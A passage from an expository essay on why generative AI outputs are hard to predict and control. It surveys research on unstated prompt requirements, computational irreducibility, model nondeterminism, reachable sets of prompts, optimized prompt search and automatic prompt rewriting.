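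The river illustrates the information argument very clearly. The request doesn't mention it, and it turns up under most seeds, so it comes from the weights. Models from competing companies also produce it, perhaps because they learned from similar text, though Jiang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear. Nobody has measured how often people would answer with a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they paid people for. If people chose the river as often as models do, there would be less reason to worry about models narrowing human culture, but the river in the models' output would still come from the weights.

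Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so chance has more influence on the answers to other requests. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, or instructed it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A few extra words can evidently make a model give its most common answer less often, as one would expect if that answer had filled a gap in the prompt.

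### Leaving things out, and putting everything in

Users often want a model to fill gaps from its weights, so that they don't have to specify, for example, that a bus has wheels. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a company might care about but the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. One requirement for travel advice, for example, was to remind people about visas. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and left out the other ten. Scripts and language models checked the outputs, and on a sample the language models agreed with human checkers 95.6 percent of the time.

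In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That figure was 70.7 percent for format requirements and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. This fits the idea that the weights contain what is usual, since a short summary at the top suits nearly any answer and a monsoon warning suits very few. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percent.

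Yang and colleagues also tested directly what the weights contribute by keeping the prompts the same and switching to newer versions of the models. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce it than the May version. Across all the updates they studied, performance fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. So what a user has learned about a model's behavior may stop being true when the company replaces the weights, especially for behavior she relied on without asking for it.

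Stating more requirements in a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When Yang and colleagues put a single requirement in the prompt, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3, a smaller open model. Some of the requirements conflicted, but others failed for no apparent reason, such as using analogies and examples, where GPT-4o's success dropped by 81.3 percent. An automatic search for the best subset of requirements to state improved Llama's results by 3.8 percent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent, mostly by leaving out what the model would have done anyway.

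The scale was modest and the models date from 2024, so current ones may well cope with longer lists. But better models won't remove the limit set by the information argument. A user who wants to determine every detail has to supply as many bits as the details contain, and by then she has more or less written the story. Chiang imagines a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a different hundred thousand words of novel. He grants that its user might deserve to be called the author, but doubts any company would want to sell it.

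### Choosing among results

Counting only the words of the first prompt leaves out the work people do after it. Few people who care about a picture accept the first one. They generate several, pick the best, ask for variations and continue for hours. We can estimate how many bits of information this work adds.

Suppose the program shows four versions of the bus driver at a time, and the user picks one and asks for four more like it. Each pick adds at most two bits of information, and fewer if two of the four look the same to her or if her preference was predictable. After 600 picks, she has added at most 1,200 bits, about as much as a prompt of just under 60 words contains at the generous estimate of 15.6 bits per token. A 300-kilobyte image file has 2.4 million bits, so her 600 picks account for at most 0.05 percent of them.

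The film director Bennett Miller went much further. According to Chiang, he generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Selecting 20 pictures out of 100,000 takes about 270 bits, or less than 14 per picture. Miller contributed more than that, because he also wrote detailed prompts and had the program revise its images repeatedly. But a separate yes or no to each of the hundred thousand images would add at most 100,000 bits, or 5,000 per exhibited picture. Visitors who saw only the twenty pictures couldn't have told how many others he had rejected. Miller has said that he couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E, the same problem Yang and colleagues found with updates.

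A few bits can still decide something important. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item from a million, and one bit can decide whether the bus stands in daylight or in the dark. If the user always chooses by composition and light, she may end up with the composition and light she wanted. The seeds produced four different pictures, but her judgment, rather than chance, determines which one goes forward.

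But she can only choose between versions that differ. If the weights put a peaked cap on every bus driver, the driver wears one in all four versions and may wear one in the next four, and the cap could still be there after 600 rounds of choosing. To remove it, she has to notice it and type "no cap".

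## Predicting an output before the model has produced it

The user who ran the bus driver prompt thirty times learned that the driver would probably be called Maria. Suppose she now fixes the seed and uses a server that reproduces its results exactly. The weights, prompt and seed then determine what is in the suitcase before the program starts, but she still has no idea what it is.

A process is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output. It is predictable only if someone can know the output, or some feature of it, in advance. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that science has long had examples of deterministic processes that are unpredictable. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Computer programs are deterministic too, yet no algorithm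 can answer every question about what programs will eventually do. Zwirn and Delahaye focus mainly on another obstacle, time. A forecast has to arrive before the event, and for some processes there may be no faster way to get the result than to run them from start to finish.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible and conjectured that they are common. His main examples were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that gives each cell's next value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours. For rule 30, one of the 256 such rules, nobody knows how to find the value of a given cell in a given row without running the system, according to Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*.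 By contrast, a person can calculate 3 to the power of 64 by starting with 3 and squaring six times, instead of multiplying by three again and again.

"No faster way" is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye consider a program that computes something slightly different from the automaton's state at every step and corrects the difference at the end. This program saves no work, so it shouldn't count as a shortcut, even though it never passes through the automaton's own states.

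Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, defines irreducibility in terms of enumerating machines. If *f(n)* is the state after *n* steps, an enumerating machine writes out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f(n)*. An approximation of such a machine may write other values, as long as a short computation turns each into the right *f(i)*. "Short" means a time of at most the order of *T(n)/n*, where *T(n)* is the time the fastest program needs to compute *f(n)*, so it is roughly the average time per step. The function is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it has to work through such an approximation for every *n*, and irreducible if every program has to do so for infinitely many *n*. Zwirn proves that no program can compute a strongly irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor.

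Zwirn offers candidates for functions that meet this definition. One counts how many starting patterns in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, are still alive after *n* steps. But "a rigorous proof remains to be found", and ten years later *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still referred to candidates. Zenil and colleagues think Wolfram's principle is best read as a claim that people know of no shortcut, not that none exists.

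Zenil and colleagues also tried to find shortcuts by brute force, using Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They ran every machine of a certain small type, nearly three million of them, on 21 inputs each. If a machine hadn't finished after 1,000 steps on some input, they used a mathematics program to predict the missing result from the results for the other inputs. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a blank and 18, the program filled in 15. That is probably right, but the general way to check it is to run the machine for longer, and the machine may never stop. Someone who predicts a language model's next answer from its answers to many similar requests is in much the same position.

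### Language models as general-purpose computers

A machine is computationally universal if it can carry out any algorithm, given suitable instructions and enough memory. An ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proved the same of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Schuurmans and colleagues used a Lag system, a very primitive computer from the 1960s that consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. In their version, each step finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If the string is ABC and the rule for AB gives D, the string becomes BCD. They showed that 2,027 such rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols can imitate a Turing machine already known to be universal. They then developed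 a single standing instruction under which Gemini, at temperature zero, gave the right output for every rule. The Lag system only applies these rules, so checking each one is enough to show that the model can run any program on any input.

The arrangement in the proof differs from a chatbot in how it handles memory. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time (its context window), but universal computation needs unlimited memory. In the proof, the window therefore moves along a string that can grow without limit, and the model sees two symbols at a time. In ordinary use, only finitely many texts could fill the window, so at temperature zero a long enough reply would eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself from there.

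Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the list to 1,857 rules and found an instruction under which Meta's Llama 4 applies all of them correctly. They also tested untrained models, whose weights were random numbers. They trained only a code that translated the symbols into inputs, leaving the model itself unchanged. Above a certain size, these models could also apply all 1,857 rules. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a model has its computing power before training, and that training makes it easier to program, so that people can do it in plain language.

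The consequences of universality for prediction depend on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of another program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

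Rice's theorem extends this to any property that some programs have and others don't, as long as it concerns what a program computes rather than how its code looks. No method can determine for every program whether it has such a property. One example is the property of printing the word "letters". Given any program P, one can build a new program that runs P, discards the result and then prints "letters". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so a reliable test for printing "letters" would also be a reliable test for stopping, which Turing showed is impossible.

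All of this also applies to a universal language model, because the string it works on can encode any program. No method can determine for every such string whether the model will ever stop, or whether a certain word will ever appear. Zenil and colleagues mention that it is also impossible to determine in general whether two Turing machines compute the same function. So no general test can determine whether two sets of instructions would make a model with unlimited memory do the same job.

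### What the theorems leave open

For several reasons, the theorems don't show that a language model's output is mathematically unpredictable.

Every commercial model has a length limit, so anyone with access can find out whether the word "letters" will appear by running the model until it stops. This may be slow, but it always gives an answer. The remaining question is whether there is a faster way, and irreducibility is hard to apply to a single finite output. As Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program for any single finite result is one that already contains the result and prints it, so by their definition no single story is irreducible. The question only makes sense for a general method, which would have to give the exact output for every prompt with much less computation than the model uses.

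The theorems also concern worst cases. They show that every method of prediction fails on some input, but not that it fails often or on anything a person would type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a theorem about a closely related problem. Under at least one standard of what counts as an acceptable answer, every language model, whatever its design or training, gives unacceptable answers to infinitely many inputs. As the title indicates, such answers can still be extremely rare, because the inputs that produce them can be a tiny share of those people use.

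Universality is easy to achieve, and it doesn't make every output hard to predict. A laptop is a universal machine up to the size of its memory, but everyone can predict what it will display for 2 + 2. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a modest factor across all programs, but that is because it has to run the hard programs as well as the easy ones. Universality also has little to do with ordinary replies, since the experiment with random weights shows that an untrained model is universal even though it writes gibberish. A bare list of 1,857 rules is universal too. No theorem settles whether "a bus driver who finds a locked suitcase" leads to a computation that nobody could shorten.

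Commercial incentives give a more practical reason to doubt that anyone will find a way to predict the exact text with much less computation than running the model. Such a method would make the model cheaper to run, and companies that spend billions on computing have every reason to look for one. They have found partial shortcuts. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is faster than producing them one at a time. But the large model still has to check the guesses, so for now, finding out exactly what it will write requires running it.

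### Trial runs

A trial run can still be useful. A person can read a story the model has written before sending it to anyone, and a company can test its support model on a thousand old complaints before customers use it. The trial run predicts the next run exactly if the model repeats the same output.

On a standard server, a model often won't give the same output when it runs the same prompt again. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab that produced 80 different answers about Richard Feynman at temperature zero, the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000 runs. Predicting that answer for the next run would therefore be wrong more than nine times out of ten. His birth date was easier to predict, since all 1,000 answers gave May 11, 1918, before they diverged over how to name his birthplace.

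*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps to explain this pattern. It examines how much rounding errors shift token probabilities when the same model runs on different chips or with different batch sizes. The shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where no token was close to certain.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer pass through more of these undecided points. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a small rounding difference in the early tokens can send such a model down a different line of reasoning, which may end in a different answer. Changing the number or type of processors can cause such a difference. So a company that tests a model on one set of machines and runs it on another has tested something slightly different from what its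 customers get. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI includes a "fingerprint" with its replies, which helps users track such changes.

A trial run also predicts the output only for the prompt the tester used, and real users word things differently. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that seemingly harmless changes to a prompt's format, such as different separators or spacing, can change how well a model performs on a test. Lu and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2022 from changing the order of the worked examples. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites both results and adds that an evaluation's conclusions can change even when the prompt stays the same, because the evaluators drew a different sample. An extra comma in the bus driver prompt changes the numbers in every forward pass. If two words are almost tied somewhere in the second paragraph, that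 may change which one the model picks, and so whether there is money in the suitcase.

The broad features of an output can be easier to predict than its details, and an extra comma in the prompt is unlikely to change them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes a small experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs with the same prompt. Its success rate was close to 96 percent every time. For 33 of the requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases in all three runs, although the test cases themselves could differ. Three runs aren't many, but the first would have been enough to predict how well the others would go, though not what a particular test case would contain.

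### Asking for less detail

Even an extremely good forecaster has almost no chance of predicting the exact text. Someone who could guess each next token correctly 99% of the time would get all 1,330 tokens of the story right about once in 640,000 attempts. Similarly, nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but a simple equation describes the air's pressure. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses this example to argue that irreducibility "is not absolute" and depends on the level of description. Describing a system by fewer, larger-scale properties is called coarse-graining.

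Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested the idea on Wolfram's 256 rules. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random, and nobody knows whether the rule is irreducible. But if we group the cells in threes and record only whether each group is full, meaning all three cells are 1, the groups follow a much simpler rule, number 128. Under that rule, a group stays full only if it and both its neighbours were full. One step for the groups corresponds to three steps for the cells.

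Solid stretches of ones therefore shrink from both ends at a constant speed. A person can work out, without simulating anything, that a stretch of 3,000 ones will have 1,000 left after 1,000 steps, but she still can't predict the speckled pattern around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained version of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 include rule 30, and they don't know whether more computing power would have helped. Some of the coarse versions give correct but useless predictions. Rule 110 is universal, and its coarse version is completely predictable, but only because it records whether a group of five cells reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces that combination, so after the first step the answer is always no. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that a coarse description becomes almost certain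 to exist as the groups get larger, because the large-scale rules become so simple.

A better example is a system constructed so that each cell has both a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. The letters are as unpredictable as anything can be, but anyone who ignores them can easily predict the digits. A support desk's replies may well be similar, with wording that varies from run to run but a greeting that stays the same.

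Zenil and colleagues object that nobody can know whether such predictions will keep working for every starting row and any number of steps. This seems wrong for rule 146, because checking the 512 possible strips of nine cells is enough to confirm that the coarse rule holds for every row and any number of steps. The objection does apply to language models, which have no comparable list of cases to check, so a regularity found in a sample of a model's replies may not hold outside that sample. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a process can be irreducible in its details and still predictable in some larger respect. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model's replies are predictable in the respects that people care about.

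### Reading the reply off the prompt

In one such experiment, reported in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers in a model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it had produced a token. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict general attributes of the coming reply from those numbers. The attributes were the length of the reply, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which of four kinds of animal would appear in a story, which of five answers the model would choose after explaining itself, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its agreement or disagreement with a statement would match the facts.

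The experiments used eight fairly small models, each with seven or eight billion weights. In models trained to follow instructions, the probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with what the models went on to write. The correlation was weaker in models without that training. The probes for the other attributes did clearly better than chance. They also worked, though less accurately, on prompts from sources they had not been trained on. In a further test with larger models, up to 72 billion weights, the bigger models in each family were easier to predict.

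For the story, this would mean a forecast after one forward pass instead of 1,330. But the story task in the experiment was much easier. The model was given a story's opening sentence and had to add one sentence introducing a new animal, so the probe had to predict at most a few dozen words ahead. The probes were also less accurate in the middle of a reply than at the beginning, and improved again towards the end, when the text already written revealed more.

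All the replies came from greedy decoding. With random sampling, even a perfect reading of the model's internal state could reveal only the probabilities of different outcomes, because that state doesn't contain the random seed. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to predict these probabilities instead of a single outcome, but leave this for later work.

Dong and colleagues call what they found "planning", which is more than their experiment shows. A probe can succeed because the model has settled on an animal in advance, or just because certain openings tend to lead to certain animals. They acknowledge that they haven't established whether the internal states they read influence what the model writes. Other researchers have shown such influence more directly, in a case where a model picked its rhyme before writing the line. Whether the probe detects a plan or only a correlation doesn't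 matter to someone who only wants to forecast the output.

A probe uses the model's internal numbers, so the company that runs the model can use one, and so can anyone who downloads an open model, but a customer of a commercial service can't. The customer could instead ask the model to predict its own output. Dong and colleagues tested this approach by instructing models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before giving them. Estimates from models without instruction training had almost no relation to the real length. Most of the other models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes.

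### Forecasting many runs, and forecasting without instruments

A company that serves millions of people may care less about any one reply than about how often something goes wrong. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests. A test with a thousand prompts will almost certainly find no cases, but ten million requests will produce about ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such cases. The researchers estimated how likely each prompt was to lead to the bad behaviour, even if the chance was minute, rather than recording only whether it did. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added more prompts, and extended the curve to the number of requests expected in use. In their tests, this gave useful forecasts for much larger numbers of requests than they had sampled.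 The method relies on the test prompts being similar to those that real users send, and people trying to provoke the behaviour will send different ones.

Most people have no probes or curves, so they guess what a model can do from what they have seen it do well or badly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had done on one question and asked how they thought it would do on another. The guesses were informative but systematically flawed, because people generalized from one success to the next more or less as they would with a person. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen it succeed trusted it with questions it then got wrong.

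The models in that study are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But fewer mistakes help a forecaster only if the remaining ones occur where she expects them. The people in the study saw very little of the model before they had to guess. The retoucher has an advantage over them because she has watched it fail on the same kind of request she will make next.

The person who types the bus driver prompt can count on a bus driver, a suitcase and a length near a thousand words, because she asked for them and current models are good at following such instructions. She has run the prompt before, so she can also expect the name Maria, though not with certainty. She can only estimate how likely the suitcase is to contain any particular thing. To know the exact sentence in which the lock springs open, she has to generate it in advance, and even then the prediction holds only if the later run uses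 the same server, seed and prompt.

The man standing next to the robot arm has much less information. He may not have heard the instruction, he can't see through the arm's camera, and nobody could predict 2,100 joint positions. But he doesn't need to predict them to know whether the arm can reach him. If it is 80 centimetres long and bolted to the table, he is out of its reach at two metres, whatever the model does. Similarly, if the company tells the refund customer which four steps its support model can take, she knows it will take one of those, even though she can't tell which.

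## What the person who starts a generation can control

A person may be able to predict an output without being able to control it, or the reverse. An engineer with a probe might know that the support model is about to escalate a refund without knowing which words in the prompt would prevent it. The person who wrote the bus driver prompt can't predict what the suitcase will contain, but if she adds "the suitcase is full of letters", it almost certainly will be. Prediction starts from a given input, whereas control requires that an input producing the wanted output exists and that someone can find it.

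### The reachable set

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, the reachable set contains everything that an operator can make a system do from a given starting point. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this idea to language models. They divide the input into a fixed text $x_0$, such as "The suitcase was full of", and a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens, which goes in front of it and which the user can choose freely. The reachable set is then

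$$R^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k,\ \text{the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}.$$

The temperature is zero, so each prompt has exactly one continuation. A model is fully controllable if, for every fixed text and every possible output, some prompt, however long, produces that output. Nobody could test that, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a weaker, measurable property. Given a collection of fixed texts, each paired with a wanted output, a model is *k*-ε controllable if the share of wanted outputs that no prompt of *k* tokens can produce is at most ε.

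In the main experiment, researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model produce the next token in the article. They succeeded more than 97 percent of the time with each of three models, but the model often already assigns a high probability to the true next token. For a harder test, they targeted the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest after each of 25 passages, and found prompts that worked for at least 85 percent of them. When they drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, including very unlikely tokens, they succeeded for 46.43 percent with Falcon-7b, a model with seven billion weights.

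Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens for which the search found a working prompt, a token's original rank had little to do with how long the prompt had to be. The percentages are all minimums, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a single attention layer. The layer's output combines contributions from the fixed text and the prompt. If the fixed text moves the output too far from the wanted one, the prompt can't correct it. The largest shift a prompt can correct grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The proof covers one layer of a model that has dozens, and the experiments cover one token of output. A prompt that forces "letters" to follow "The suitcase was full of" doesn't determine the other 1,329 tokens of the story.

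Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues had defined controllability for whole sentences a few months earlier in *Taming AI Bots* (2023). They call a sentence meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text found on the internet. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads the model to that sentence with a probability close to 1 in a limited number of steps. They also treat a meaning as a set of equivalent sentences, any of which will do for a user who cares about content rather than wording. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings.

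This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model effectively matches inputs to outputs one to one at the level of meanings, so that every meaning has an input that leads to it. This postulate already contains most of the conclusion. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also calls the assumptions strong, and adds that the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

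### What no prompt can reach

A person can't fully control the exact output with a prompt shorter than that output, because there are more possible outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens, and at temperature zero each has one continuation. There are 50,000 times as many texts of eleven tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of them.

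Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a similar limit for soft prompts. These are lists of numbers that researchers feed into the model in place of tokens, and they can take many values that correspond to no word. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a model can't distinguish between soft prompts that are nearly the same, which leaves only a finite number of different ones. If a soft prompt has *m* positions, some texts become unreachable once their length *n* exceeds

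$$n^* = \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\; m,$$

where *d* is how many numbers represent a position, *r* is how large they can get, ε is the precision and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Beyond this length, the reachable share of all texts shrinks exponentially.

Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction on small models from four families by training soft prompts to reproduce book passages and random strings of tokens. Success stayed high up to a certain output length, then dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of positions in the prompt. Book passages could be longer than random strings, presumably because ordinary text is easier for a model to guess. Even their most refined bound was about 5 to 11 times higher than the measured limits.

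The newer work does not contradict the 97 percent figure for single tokens, but no model can be fully controllable in the sense that Bhargava and colleagues defined. For someone who wants a story, this matters less than it might seem, because nearly all the unreachable texts are gibberish. She can get almost any readable text by pasting it into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it, but copying also has limits. Models that Meyer and colleagues trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond a certain length.

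### Search instead of planning

Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts with programs that tried large numbers of candidates, not by reasoning about the model. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) describe one such method in *Evil twins are not that evil*. The program starts with ten tokens and a target continuation. It uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements at each position would make the continuation more likely, draws 256 of the promising ones at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. It does this up to fifty times, and the researchers discard the prompt if the model still doesn't produce the exact continuation.

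Most of the resulting prompts are unreadable. One of them contains the fragments "Ryan", "SP", "184" and "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and it makes the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Nobody who wanted that sentence would have thought to ask for it this way. Finding 2,473 such prompts took about 600 hours of processor time for a model with only 1.4 billion weights.

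The prompts make somewhat more sense in hindsight, though recognizing which tokens matter is much easier than composing such a prompt beforehand. The last token usually connects naturally to the beginning of the continuation, as the quotation mark does here, and replacing it nearly always ruins the result. The program could delete at least one token from 73 percent of the prompts without changing the continuation, so some of the apparent nonsense was padding. Rakotonirina and colleagues labelled the tokens they thought important after seeing both prompt and continuation. Their labels were informative, since the tokens they picked had a median of 2 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, against 15 for the rest.

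They found something similar with ordinary English text, where they could delete an average of 61 percent of the tokens from a passage without changing what the model wrote next. So a person who writes a careful prompt may also be wrong about which of her words matter.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that people will have to search for a prompt that produces the output they want. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any prompt of limited length produces a given output is NP-complete, even with a single output and at temperature zero. Anyone can check a proposed prompt fairly quickly by running the model, but nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

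As with the halting problem, this result concerns the worst case. The proof constructs transformers (the type of network behind most language models) for which finding the right prompt amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle. Getting letters into a suitcase is easy, because companies train models to follow instructions. Planning works for the things people commonly ask for in words, but not when someone wants an exact sentence without dictating it, or a particular expression on the driver's face that they can picture but not describe.

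### One long prompt or many corrections

A user can try to settle everything in one long prompt, or start with a short one and correct the results. Engineers call the first approach open-loop control. An oven timer works this way, since it switches the oven off after a set time whether or not the cake is done. The second approach is closed-loop control, which a thermostat uses when it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies the choice of a prompt as open-loop control.

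Long prompts also cause problems. Yang and colleagues found that models met each requirement less reliably when a prompt contained nineteen requirements instead of one. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a prompt much longer than the task can make the model give the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested how well corrections work. The researchers asked three small language models for a story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate program scored the story, and an automatic reply told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. This went on for five turns. They counted a level as controllable if they could reach it from at least 90 percent of the opening conversations they tried.

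Feedback alone did not make any of the models controllable over the whole range. When the first prompt also included five examples, two of the three became controllable over that range by the fifth turn. For those two, five examples without feedback worked better than five turns of feedback without examples. For the third, the feedback worked better. Feedback also made the models overshoot. If a story was too formal, the next one was often far too informal, even though both scores were in the model's context.

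A model that can reach every level may still miss the one requested. Cheng and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how closely the output matches the request. In tests without examples, even a model with 14 billion weights missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. When asked for a specific number of objects from 0 to 20 on a white background, the best image model was typically off by 3.5. Image models offered even less control over where an object appeared, and none over how saturated the colors were.

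The models were small, and a person can give much more helpful feedback than a formula with two numbers. Current large models probably do better on formality. But the distinction between reach and calibration is useful at any size, because practice can correct poor calibration. If stories requested at 0.3 usually come out at 0.5, a user can learn to ask for 0.1. The retoucher's knowledge of which phrases give soft light also comes from practice, and such knowledge moves a player along the axis of transparency that Fels and colleagues drew for instruments.

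Practice can't teach a user what the next random seed will do, and it can't expand the set of outputs that prompts can produce. If no prompt makes the model put the cup in the top left corner of an image, practice won't help her get it there. Closed-loop control, in which she checks and corrects the output as it develops, requires less knowledge than planning because she only has to recognize a good result when she sees it. For example, she can have the model write a story one paragraph at a time and approve the contents of a suitcase before it continues. The approved text then becomes part of the input for the next paragraph. Each approval adds only a bit or two of information, but she can use it to settle the detail she cares about.

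This works only if she can step in before the damage is done. Someone directing the robot arm can correct it by saying "higher" or "stop" if it moves slowly enough for her to react. If the support model refuses a refund and closes the case, its operator sees the result too late to correct that run and can only change the next one.

### Prompts that change on the way

A user may also be wrong about what prompt the model received. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it had GPT-4, a language model, rewrite users' prompts before the image model received them. According to documentation cited in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (Salvaggio, 2023), the rewriting added detail and replaced the names of public figures and living artists with generic descriptions. OpenAI acknowledged side effects, such as blindfolds on people the prompt described as blind.

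Salvaggio reports that in 2022 Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence that DALL-E 3's predecessor was already adding words such as "black" or "woman" to prompts like "doctor" to make the pictures more diverse.

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its cloud service on March 4, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, but other image tools still rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's current documentation, when a program generates images through OpenAI's main language model, for example GPT-5.5, that model automatically revises the prompt, and programmers can read the revised version in the response. With xAI's image tool, the language model writes the image prompt, but xAI also offers direct access to the image model for people who want to use their exact words.

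Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter for Google's Imagen models that is on by default. Programmers can turn it off, though Google warns that quality may suffer. Google returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, so people who write longer, more detailed prompts can't see how the rewriter changed them.

When a rewriter turns "bus driver, suitcase, night" into a full description, the picture may well match what the user had in mind better than her own words would have. But rewriting makes it harder for her to learn from experience. Suppose she changes "coat" to "jacket" and the light changes as well. If she can't see the rewritten prompt, she can't tell whether her new word changed the light or the rewriter added a sentence about street lamps. The rewriter is also a language model that can make random draws of its own, so fixing the image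 model's seed is no longer enough to guarantee the same picture.

### Controls between the instruction and the output

Musicians already use levels of description that fall between "play this sadly" and the hundreds of thousands of numbers in a sound recording. MIDI-DDSP, which Yusong Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives users access to these levels. It generates the sound of single instruments, such as a violin or flute, in three stages.

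The top level consists of the notes, with their pitch and timing. One network uses these to predict a performance, described by six properties for each note: volume, how the volume fluctuates, where in the note it peaks, vibrato, brightness and the noise of the attack. Another network turns the performance into synthesis settings that change from moment to moment, such as the exact pitch and the strength of each overtone. A conventional synthesizer then computes the sound from those settings using fixed formulas.

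A user can let the system do everything from the notes down, or she can step in at any stage. If the third note sounds too plain, she can increase its vibrato, and the later stages recompute the sound to match. She doesn't have to find a phrase that means "more vibrato on the third note only" and hope the model interprets it correctly. She can also go down a level and draw the pitch curve by hand.

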